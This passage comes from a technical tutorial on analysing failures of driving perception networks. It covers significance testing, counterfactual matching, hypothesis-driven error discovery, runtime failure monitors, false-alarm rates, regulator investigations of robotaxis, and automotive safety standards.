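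The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones, instead of the risk of any false finding. The developers sort the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.0025, and accept it and all the smaller ones. The pushchair group would pass if at least one other group had a p-value of 0.005 or less. The low-sun group probably would, because roughly 100 misses among 500 people in the held-out half practically rule out chance. This correction seems sensible for deciding which groups deserve more recordings, because a false alarm only creates some extra work, but the stricter one is easier to defend for a claim in a safety case.

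The same calculation weakens one of Alblas and colleagues' results. Their classifier was right on only 71% of the dog photographs in a cluster with cluttered backgrounds and blur, compared with about 90% overall. But the cluster contains only 14 images, four of which were misclassified. At the overall error rate, four or more errors would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.04, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.006 for nine clusters.

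All these p-values assume that the pedestrians are independent. If the 150 entries were 75 people who each appeared twice with the same result, there would be nine misses among 75 people, and p would rise to about 0.035. This is another reason to count each person once per recording.

### Comparing like with like

A group can pass the test even if its description is wrong. People with pushchairs may be partly hidden more often than others, or a larger share of them may have walked past the car on dark afternoons. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, examined this problem with simulated street scenes.

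The simulator, CARLA, draws its pedestrians from a set of 3D figures. The researchers trained a segmentation network on 7,394 images and measured the IoU for each of 24,424 pedestrians. Two figures, numbers 9 and 23, had clearly lower average scores than the rest. To find out whether the figures themselves were responsible, the researchers compared them with four figures that the network handled well:

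1. Take each pedestrian with one of the two figures in the smaller set.
2. In the other set, find the pedestrian who is most similar in distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position.
3. Discard the pair if the two are too different.
4. Average the difference in IoU over the remaining pairs.

| Well-handled figure | Gap to figure 9, all | Gap to figure 9, matched | Gap to figure 23, all | Gap to figure 23, matched |
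|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

After matching, the gap for figure 9 nearly vanished. That figure had mostly appeared in difficult positions, where the network also performs badly on other figures. The gap for figure 23 grew slightly, so that figure had appeared in somewhat easier circumstances, which hid part of the network's weakness on it. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that more training images of figure 23 could help, while adding more of figure 9 would be an inefficient repair.

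Pedestrians with figure 4 who matched someone with figure 9 had an average IoU of 0.41, while those who matched nobody averaged 0.60. Comparing the circumstances of the two groups could reveal what makes the matched pedestrians so difficult.

The method can match only on recorded features, which explain only part of the variation in IoU. The difference in IoU between randomly paired pedestrians had a standard deviation of about 0.35, and matching on a single feature reduced this by at most 13%. Matching on more features reduced it further, but with diminishing returns. The researchers also excluded every pedestrian with an IoU of zero, meaning those the network missed completely, so their results concern how well the network outlines people it has at least partly detected. To apply the method to a list of misses, developers would have to include these pedestrians and compare miss rates.

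Matching could change the diagnosis for the invented detector. Suppose the developers match each of the 150 people with pushchairs to someone without one who is equally tall in the image, equally well lit and equally hidden. If the detector missed 17 of these partners, compared with 18 people with pushchairs, the pushchair itself would hardly matter. The detector would plausibly be missing people with pushchairs because their legs are hidden, which would fit the findings of Khoshkdahan and colleagues on hidden joints. The right training images would then show people behind all sorts of low obstacles, not just pushchairs.

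Matching is called a counterfactual comparison because it estimates what would have happened with a different figure in the same place, without changing the scene. A simulator could provide stronger evidence by swapping the figure and rendering the image again. Gannamaneni and colleagues considered this too resource-intensive for large numbers of pedestrians, but it may be feasible for the few groups that have passed every other test.

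### Stating the hypothesis first

GH-ESD, a method from Zhang and colleagues at Apple, reverses the usual order. It first produces hypotheses about what could make a detector fail and then tests each one, so it needs no clusters.

The hypotheses come from two sources. A language model lists likely difficulties from general knowledge, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model also describes objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features of these descriptions into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then checks every object, detected correctly or not, against every hypothesis. Its prompt includes the object's box, and the score is

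c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw values for the answers "yes" and "no". Values of 2 and 1 give a score of 0.73. On one graphics card, the model that Zhang and colleagues chose handles 1,000 images in about ten seconds.

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, the detector should fail more often the better an object fits it. GH-ESD keeps only objects with a fit score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and moves a window along the list. It fits a straight line to the errors in each window and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. For example, if the error rate rises from 5% at a score of 0.6 to 10%, 20% and 25% at scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the slope is 0.7 and the hypothesis passes. On real data, "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend,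 and there were too few examples of cars hidden by trees.

This test can miss a severe weakness. If a detector misses 40% of the people who fit a description, whether their score is 0.6 or 0.95, the line is flat and the hypothesis may fail. An irrelevant hypothesis could also pass by luck, because only the steepest window counts and a window can contain as few as five objects. The researchers tried a rank correlation too, which measures whether errors and scores rise together, at several window sizes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was almost the same (0.78 instead of 0.77), and its results remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Because it provides p-values, it seems the better choice for safety evidence.

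To evaluate the method, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images, including the validation sets of COCO and KITTI. They ran four detectors, and three experts studied the errors and defined 21 weaknesses. Annotators then matched errors to these definitions, which took 1,500 hours including work on a parallel set for segmentation. The table shows the share of the 5, 10 or 20 highest-ranked objects that belonged to the known weakness. In this test, HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD.

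| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted to detection | 35% | 28% | 20% |
| HiBug, adapted to detection | 34% | 31% | 26% |
| HiBug2 | 77% | 63% | 52% |
| GH-ESD | 78% | 73% | 66% |

GH-ESD was hardly better than HiBug2 among the top five objects, but its lead grew further down the list. Its hypotheses were also far easier to review, because there were only 102, compared with HiBug2's 3,666 combinations. About 74% of the hypotheses matched a known weakness, against 36% of the combinations. The same language model wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the matches, so its judgements may have been biased towards its own wording.

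The language model's general knowledge contributed more than the images did. With only the model's own hypotheses, 62% of the top ten objects were correct, compared with 21% for hypotheses drawn from the images and 73% for both together. This suggests that the method is best at finding difficulties that people have already written about. The benchmark is also cleaner than a real list of failures, because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the 21 weaknesses with the correct answer. This left no unexplained errors that could distort the methods' results.

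### Choosing images for retraining

Once the developers have confirmed a cause, they usually look for more training images that show it, and they have to decide which recordings to label.

HUDD groups failures by internal relevance maps, and SAFE groups them by embeddings. Both then select images close to any of the failure groups from an unlabelled pool. People label only the selected images, and developers retrain the network on them together with the original data. In the reported tests, both methods improved accuracy more than random selection did. The tests mostly involved small networks that monitor drivers, so they don't show how large the gain would be for a pedestrian detector.

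Selecting which images to label should help. The invented detector would miss about 120 of 2,000 randomly chosen pedestrians, compared with about 400 of 2,000 from a region of latent space with a 20% error rate. The same labelling effort would therefore yield more than three times as many examples that the detector can't yet handle. But closeness in latent space doesn't confirm a cause. If the pushchair group really consists of people with hidden legs, a search for similar images might return mainly pushchairs rather than other people with hidden legs.

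A verbal description avoids some of this, since developers can apply it to any collection of images. Zhang and colleagues used their vision-language model to search COCO's training images for one confirmed weakness, bicycles partly hidden by a person. They then compared two ways of retraining Faster R-CNN. The baseline was ordinary further training on all images with bicycles. The other method grouped objects by class and by whether the image was likely to contain a partly hidden bicycle, and gave more weight to the groups with larger errors.

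| Faster R-CNN | Average precision, bicycles | Average recall, bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary further training | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Training weighted by group | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The comparison behind the 5-point gain in average precision over ordinary training isn't fair, because the weighted version used a learning rate five times as high. It therefore changed the network much more at each step, which alone could account for a large part of the difference. The adaptive weights can hardly have mattered. After each step, the method multiplies a group's weight by e^(0.00001 · L), where L is the group's loss. Over about 2,000 steps, a group whose loss stayed one unit above another's would gain only 2% in weight relative to the other. The method also averages the loss within each group before combining the groups, which gives rare groups more influence from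 the start and may have helped. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to repeat the baseline with the higher learning rate. They also report results for bicycles as a whole but not for partly hidden ones, so it is unclear whether the weakness they targeted improved.

For the invented detector, a fair test would compare three versions trained with identical settings: one without new images, one with 2,000 random ones and one with 2,000 selected ones. Training each version several times from different random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance.

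### Checking the repair

The most obvious mistake is to test the new detector on images it was trained on. Developers should not split a recording between the training and test data, just as they should not split one between the two halves of the test set. They should also keep edited or generated versions of test images out of the training data.

Even the held-out half is no longer a neutral test, because the developers chose which groups to repair based on high miss rates in that half. Some of those rates were high partly by chance and would probably drop somewhat on new recordings without any repair. To avoid mistaking this drop for success, the developers can run both the old and the new detector on recordings they have not yet used.

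Developers also need to look for new failures, because retraining changes the weights that the network uses for everything else. Suppose that on 5,000 new pedestrians, the old detector misses 300 and the new one 290. The new detector might find 60 people whom the old one missed, and miss 50 whom the old one found. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 40% of the time. And if 20 of the 50 new misses are children, the new detector could be more dangerous despite its better total. Developers should therefore group the new misses as they did the original ones, and retest for every weakness they repaired earlier.

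Whether a repair works can remain uncertain after its release, as a case involving Waymo's robotaxis shows. The cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop signs were extended. Waymo issued a recall (here, a legal campaign to fix a safety defect, not the share of objects found) in the form of a software update, which it had installed in its whole fleet by November 2025. In 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

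This is a serious warning, but it doesn't prove that the update had no effect. If the cars encountered many more school buses after the update, incidents could have risen even though each encounter had become safer. A proper comparison would divide the incidents in each period by the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, and account for whether people had become more likely to report incidents.

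The cause need not lie in perception either. NHTSA sent its query to find out what led to the later incidents, and Engadget does not identify a perception fault. A car may fail to detect the extended stop sign, or it may detect the sign but wrongly predict that the bus is about to leave, or apply the wrong traffic rule. The recorded output of the perception software could help distinguish these cases. If it shows that the software detected the bus, the flashing lights and the stop sign in time for the car to brake, more training images of school buses will not solve the problem.

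## Detecting failures while the vehicle is driving

Even a repaired detector will fail on some inputs. A runtime monitor is meant to recognise these failures while the vehicle is driving, using the image, the network's activations or its outputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

One kind of monitor uses out-of-distribution detection, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. For example, it can store embeddings of the training images and raise an alarm if a new image's embedding is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour among them. It needs no examples of failures, so it may respond to conditions nobody anticipated. The other kind, an error predictor, is a second network trained on the detector's past errors to recognise when the detector is likely to err again.

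The two can disagree because, as with corner cases, unusual inputs and failures overlap only partly. On a street covered in confetti, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs may raise an alarm even though the detector finds every pedestrian. It will probably not raise one for distant people half hidden by parked cars, who are common in the training data but hard to detect because they take up so few pixels.

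Researchers usually compare monitors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failing frames that the monitor flags against the share of good frames that it flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing frame gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two failing frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good frames score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failing frame has the higher score in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

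*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) applied three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to YOLOv8 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so few of them were unfamiliar, yet YOLOv8 missed 35.7% of the people. The three methods had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. On drawings, paintings, tattoos and bad-weather images, which were unfamiliar, two of the methods reached 0.66 and 0.69.

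### How to train an error predictor

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, a 2023 study, describe a procedure that most later work follows:

1. Train the detector on driving images and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on images that it was not trained on. Store its activations for each frame, compare its boxes with the annotators' labels, and mark the frame as "error" or "no error".
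3. Train a second network to predict this mark from the activations.
4. Test the second network on a third set of images.

The second step needs new images because a detector makes fewer errors on its training images, and probably different ones.

The definition of an error matters as much here as it does offline. The 2023 study marked a frame as an error if its mean average precision was below 0.5. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, a later study of lidar detectors, that this can hide missed objects. If the detector finds the only pedestrian and most of the vehicles, the frame can pass despite the missed vehicles. They therefore mark a frame as an error if the detector misses any object. But crowded frames almost always fail by this rule, so a predictor can achieve a good AUROC partly by recognising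 crowded scenes.

### Attribution maps as the monitor's input

Some early error predictors used attribution maps. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) computed saliency maps for PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. They trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from each map, and counted an error above five degrees as unsafe. The table compares the share of unsafe errors this predictor caught with the share caught by a predictor that received the camera images instead.

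| Steering angle | From saliency maps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on nearly straight roads. However, Mohseni and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't report false alarms, so the predictor that used maps might have done better only because it raised more alarms.

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) also monitors a steering network but uses no examples of failures. It computes an attribution map for each frame and reduces the map to a single number. In one of the best versions, this number is the average change from the previous frame's map, on the assumption that large changes indicate that the network is uncertain. ThirdEye then takes the highest value within a time window. To set the alarm threshold, it fits a probability distribution to these values from normal driving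 and chooses the level that only 5% of them should exceed.

The evaluation of ThirdEye covered 349 occasions when the car left the road in a simulator. Bad weather or darkness caused about a third of these failures. The rest happened in ordinary sunshine, with networks that the researchers had deliberately trained badly, for instance with wrong labels. The comparison method, SelfOracle, looks for unfamiliar camera images. The table shows the results when both methods used the highest value in each window, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were right.

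| Cause of failure | ThirdEye, recall | ThirdEye, precision | SelfOracle, recall | SelfOracle, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Badly trained networks in sunshine | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |

SelfOracle had its lowest recall on the badly trained networks. This makes sense because the images were familiar and the fault lay in the network. When SelfOracle used the average over each window, as in its original design, it predicted only 24% of these failures.

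Averaged over the three rows, ThirdEye had a recall of 99% and a precision of 44%, so more than half of its alarms were false. A small network drove the simulated car at a constant 30 miles per hour, and leaving the road was the only kind of failure. The method would be harder to use with a detector, which needs a separate map for each box and provides no box for a completely missed pedestrian. Each map requires gradients for 20 noisy copies of the image.

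### Activations as the monitor's input

Activations take less extra computation to use because the detector has already produced them. In 2023, Yatbaz and colleagues took activations from the last layer of a detector's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, and set the weakest to zero before passing the rest to the error predictor. On BDD100K, this raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81 and reduced the share of errors that the predictor missed from 24% to 11%. On KITTI, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but the share of missed errors also rose, from 37% to 49%.

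A monitor with an AUROC of 0.84 can therefore miss half of all errors, because AUROC, like mean average precision, summarizes performance across many thresholds. The KITTI result is also imprecise. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of just 98 failing frames, which would give the 49% a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way. Because the researchers chose the best of several pruning settings by their test results, some of the gain is probably luck.

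The 2024 study found that a lidar detector's failures could be predicted better from a middle layer than from the last layer. On nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings, the middle layer gave an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.892 for the last layer. Yatbaz and colleagues suspected that the last layer loses information because lidar data are sparse. The predictor needed about 2 milliseconds per frame on a graphics card, which is fast enough for use in a car.

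*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) predicts detection errors using features from all four stages of the backbone. Its method, Layer Feature Attention, averages each channel over all positions in the image, which turns each stage into one list of numbers. A small transformer then learns how much weight to give each stage. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses at least one labelled object. The table compares the AUROC of Layer Feature Attention with that of a predictor that uses only the last layer and one that uses only the detector's confidence scores.

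| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer | Four stages (LFA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

LFA had the highest AUROC in all four cases. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, averaging the four stages gave 0.820. About half of LFA's gain over the last layer therefore came from using more stages, and the rest came from learning their weights. On BDD100K, which is larger and more varied, the confidence scores alone came within 1.6 points of LFA and did slightly better than the last layer. For DETR on KITTI, LFA missed 21% of the errors at its chosen threshold, while the last-layer predictor missed only 6%, despite its lower AUROC.

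### Comparing the detector with a second network

Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), the method of Zimmermann and colleagues, compares YOLOv8's activations with an embedding from DINO, a general vision network trained without labels. Two encoders convert these into 64-dimensional vectors. The encoders are trained to make the vectors point in the same direction if YOLOv8 found every person in the image and in different directions if it missed someone. KGFP rejects an image if the angle between the vectors is too large. Two random vectors in 64 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so KGFP should by default reject an input that neither encoder can represent meaningfully.

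KGFP's threshold was set to reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 found everyone. Recall for people was 84.5% in the images it accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The best method for detecting unfamiliar inputs reached 65.5%. KGFP had the advantage of learning from labelled failures, but a predictor trained on the same labels with DINO's embedding alone reached 69.1%. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier lowered recall only slightly, to 83.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from combining the two networks.

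KGFP rejects images that probably contain missed people, but it doesn't find those people. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images it rejected. Crowded images are the most likely to contain a miss, so KGFP could raise recall considerably by rejecting them, and a car with such a monitor might get an alarm on every busy street.

The gain also did not carry over fully to unfamiliar images. KGFP raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4% in rain, snow and fog, and from 29.1% to 34.2% on average across six kinds of unfamiliar images, most of them artworks. The paper's conclusion gives recall as 85% on both familiar and new kinds of images, which contradicts these results. The researchers did not test KGFP on driving recordings or measure the delay from running a second large network.

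### Does a monitor need the network's internal features?

Nearly all of these studies show that a network's internal features predict failures. But a monitor could also use the network's outputs, which are easier to obtain. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) tested whether internal features improve failure prediction beyond what outputs alone achieve.

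The study examined two networks. LaneSegNet maps the surrounding lanes from camera images, and a frame counted as a failure if the detected lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from their true positions. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and the main criterion for failure was an average distance of more than 2 metres from a human driver's path.

For each network, Advani and colleagues trained three monitors. The first received only the network's internal features, the second received only information available outside the network, and the third received both. For LaneSegNet, the outside information was 167 features of the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length and curvature, and whether any were duplicates. For VAD, it was the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command, such as a left turn. The table shows the monitors' AUROCs, including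 those for a second kind of VAD failure.

| Failure | Internal features | Outputs and, for VAD, vehicle state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes more than 0.5 m off | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Path more than 2 m from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

In each row, the monitor without internal features did best. For LaneSegNet, adding them changed AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008). When the researchers repeated the training with five random starting points, the average change was +0.006 (−0.016 to +0.027). A small benefit is therefore possible but not established. Combining the finished scores of the two monitors gave similar results. If the car discarded the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest would be 32.9% with outputs alone and 32.8% with both.

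The comparison for VAD's main measure is partly circular, because the monitor receives the same planned path that determines whether the frame is a failure. Advani and colleagues therefore also tested failures that depend on information the path doesn't contain, such as contact with the road boundary and passing within a metre of another road user. The result held for these failures too. For the close passes, both kinds of monitor had an AUROC of about 0.70.

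A weaker comparison would have led to the opposite conclusion. When a collision in the planned path also counted as a failure, the internal features had an AUROC of 0.844, higher than the car's motion with the driving command (0.753) or the planned path with the command (0.815). However, the motion, path and command together reached 0.900. Most of the earlier studies used weak comparisons by this standard. Keser and Knoll compared LFA only with confidence scores, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not compare KGFP with any monitor based on YOLOv8's boxes.

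The audit also tested monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs. For LaneSegNet, their AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For VAD, they were 0.50 and 0.53, which is close to chance, so VAD's failures had almost nothing to do with how unusual the scene was.

Another test shows how AUROC can mislead. VAD's planned direction was wrong mostly in turns, so the driving command alone predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.795. Among sharp turns, all the monitors performed close to chance. They had learned to recognise turns rather than failures, just as a pedestrian monitor might learn to recognise crowds.

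### What the audit means for offline analysis

A monitor can work better with a network's outputs than with its internal features, even though the network computes the outputs from those features. In principle, LaneSegNet's features contain all the information in its predicted lanes and more. But a small monitor trained on limited data has to find the relevant part among hundreds of numbers, while the predicted lanes contain it in a compact form. The audit therefore measures what is easy to extract, and a more powerful monitor might extract more.

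The audit also doesn't cover missed objects, the failure that matters most for the invented detector. LaneSegNet's error score includes only lanes that the network found, so a completely missed lane doesn't affect it. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to inspect, and internal features might contribute more. Keser and Knoll's results on this are mixed. Faster R-CNN's internal features beat its confidence scores by about 11 points on KITTI but by less than 2 on BDD100K, and nobody tested both together. The audit covers only two networks and compares planned paths with recordings, without letting the planner drive.

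The audit is less damaging to offline latent analysis than it first appears, because the developers already know which pedestrians the detector missed and want to find out which misses share a cause. The detector's output can hardly help with this, since a missing box looks the same whether the cause was low sun or a hidden leg. Embeddings can separate such causes, at least those planted in the experiments of Attaoui and colleagues.

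However, the audit undermines the common argument that if a small network can predict failures from a latent space, the space must reveal more about their causes than simpler data would. Developers can run the same kind of test offline. They could first group the misses by box height, brightness and distance, then check whether embeddings reveal any weakness that this grouping didn't.

### Most alarms are false

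Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose the invented detector processes 10 frames per second and fails on 1% of them, which would fit its 6% miss rate if one frame in six contained a single pedestrian. The monitor flags 80% of the failing frames and 5% of the good ones. In one hour:

| | Frames | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 360 | 288 | 72 |
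| Good | 35,640 | 1,782 | 33,858 |
| All | 36,000 | 2,070 | 33,930 |

The monitor raises about 1,780 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds, and only 14% of its alarms are right. In general, the share of correct alarms is

precision = r · d / (r · d + (1 − r) · f)

where r is the share of failing frames, d is the share of them that the monitor flags, and f is the share of good frames that it flags. For half of the alarms to be right, f would have to drop from 5% to 0.8% with no loss of detection.

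Published monitors perform no better than this hypothetical one. In the 2024 study by Yatbaz and colleagues, the monitor that combined several layers had an AUROC of 0.929 on nuScenes. It flagged 86% of the failing frames and 13.5% of the good ones. If 1% of frames failed, it would raise about 4,800 false alarms an hour, and only 6% of its alarms would be correct.

### Smoothing over time

A monitor can wait for several flagged frames before it raises an alarm, for example at least four out of five consecutive frames. If the errors in different frames were independent, the probability of a false alarm on five good frames would be 0.00003, which amounts to about one false alarm an hour. The monitor would still catch 74% of the failures that last five frames. Waiting can delay the alarm by up to half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

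But consecutive frames look nearly the same, so their errors are not independent. If each false alarm lasted a full second, the 1,782 flagged good frames would form about 180 alarms, one every 20 seconds, and the four-out-of-five rule would remove hardly any of them. Missed failures can persist too. If the monitor responds as weakly as the detector to a dark silhouette in front of a low sun, waiting for more frames won't help. Measuring the benefit of smoothing therefore requires continuous recordings, but most of these studies judge each frame separately.

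A monitor that averages over a window of frames can miss a short spike before a failure. When ThirdEye used the average over each window instead of the highest value, its recall fell from 99% to 67%, and its precision also fell slightly.

### Choosing a response

Yatbaz and colleagues mention two responses to an alarm. A car that still relies on a human driver can ask the driver to take over, and a driverless car can carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the side of the road. At 180 false alarms an hour, a car would have to do one of these every 20 seconds, which is not possible. Stocco and colleagues argue that a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm, which is true of any single event. But a driver who gets this many false alarms will soon ignore them, and needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

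It makes sense to match the response to the reliability of the alarm. The least disruptive response is to store the frame for later labelling. With the hypothetical monitor, 14% of the stored frames would contain a failure, compared with 1% of randomly chosen ones, so even a monitor too unreliable to trigger braking could make the offline search much more efficient. A more reliable alarm might justify driving more slowly or relying more on radar and lidar, and only a very reliable one would justify a handover or a stop.

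Most of these monitors assess each frame as a whole, which further limits how the car can respond. They may indicate that the detector has probably missed someone, but not where that person is, so the car can drive more cautiously but can't steer around them.

### Two cases from US roads

The first of two cases involving poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver. The US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the system in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

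In March, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which focuses on Tesla's "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough. The agency is examining whether the system does so and whether it alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond". According to a passage from NHTSA's filing quoted in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall*, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, in the crashes the agency had reviewed.

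CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* counts nine crashes linked to the system and reports that an update by Tesla might have prevented three of them. The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which is not a finding that a defect exists. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

The case shows why AUROC is not enough to judge a monitor. An alert half a second before a crash would count as a correct detection in most of the studies above, but it would hardly help a driver who has to look up, understand the situation and brake. Of the monitors described here, only ThirdEye was tested on how early it could predict a failure, and only up to three seconds ahead.

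The second case involves Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle in Las Vegas came upon thick smoke that hid an active fire scene, and no traffic cones closed off the area (Quartz, 2026). The vehicle braked sharply while trying to get clear and then stopped. An employee took control remotely and backed it out, and nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes.

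Stopping did not make this situation safe, because the vehicle was in the firefighters' way. A week before the recall, the head of NHTSA had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). A minimum risk manoeuvre must therefore account for where the car would stop.

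An error predictor trained on missed objects might not have recognised the smoke as a problem. If smoke hides a firefighter completely, annotators can't label the firefighter, so the frame counts as one where the detector missed nobody. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might have raised an alarm, since thick smoke is rare in driving data. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that Zoox's remedy is an update that adds smoke detection. The update should help with smoke, but it won't help with other conditions that nobody thought to include.

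## Using the findings in a safety case

The developers of the invented detector now have a list of failure groups, confirmed causes for some of them, a retrained network and perhaps a runtime monitor. They still need a safety case that convinces an assessor that the car is safe enough to drive. Feifel (2025) notes in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* that no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument for automated driving exists yet. Developers therefore have to build their own, mainly from four standards.

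### What the four standards ask for

| Standard | Subject | What developers have to provide | Where a failure group fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A risk rating for each hazard, and requirements and tests as strict as the rating demands | Hardly anywhere, since the network misses people without any fault |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | Triggering conditions, measures against them, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | A confirmed group supplies a triggering condition |
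| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Evidence that the AI component meets its safety requirements | A group can reveal a gap in the training data or the network |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products as a whole | A complete safety case whose evidence others can scrutinise | A group and its tests support one claim in the case |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the situation arises, E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a 2026 Qualcomm study by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, reproduces the table that converts these classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). When all three classes are at least 1, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower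 is rated "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. A fault that disables emergency braking in city traffic might be rated S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and give ASIL D.

A network with a QM rating can still cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They rated its unintended activation as QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. But their analysis under ISO 21448 found that the perception software might mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one and activate the function when the driver still needs to steer, which could cause severe injuries.

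ISO 26262 defines controllability by the driver's ability to avoid harm through timely reactions, but a driverless car has no driver to react. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how reliably the car can switch to a fallback, such as stopping at the roadside, and how well other road users can anticipate what it will do.

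According to Hodge and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve, but not how they should verify or quantify it. So it makes sense to justify each step of the failure analysis in the safety case, including the choice of embedding and the clustering settings.

### Moving scenarios between the four areas

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows:

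| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. Before the developers grouped the misses, pedestrians in low sun were in area 3 because the car could hit them but nobody had identified the condition. Finding and confirming the group moved the scenario to area 2 but made the car no safer, since the detector still missed one in five of these pedestrians. Only a successful repair, a second sensor or a restriction on driving moves the scenario to area 1.

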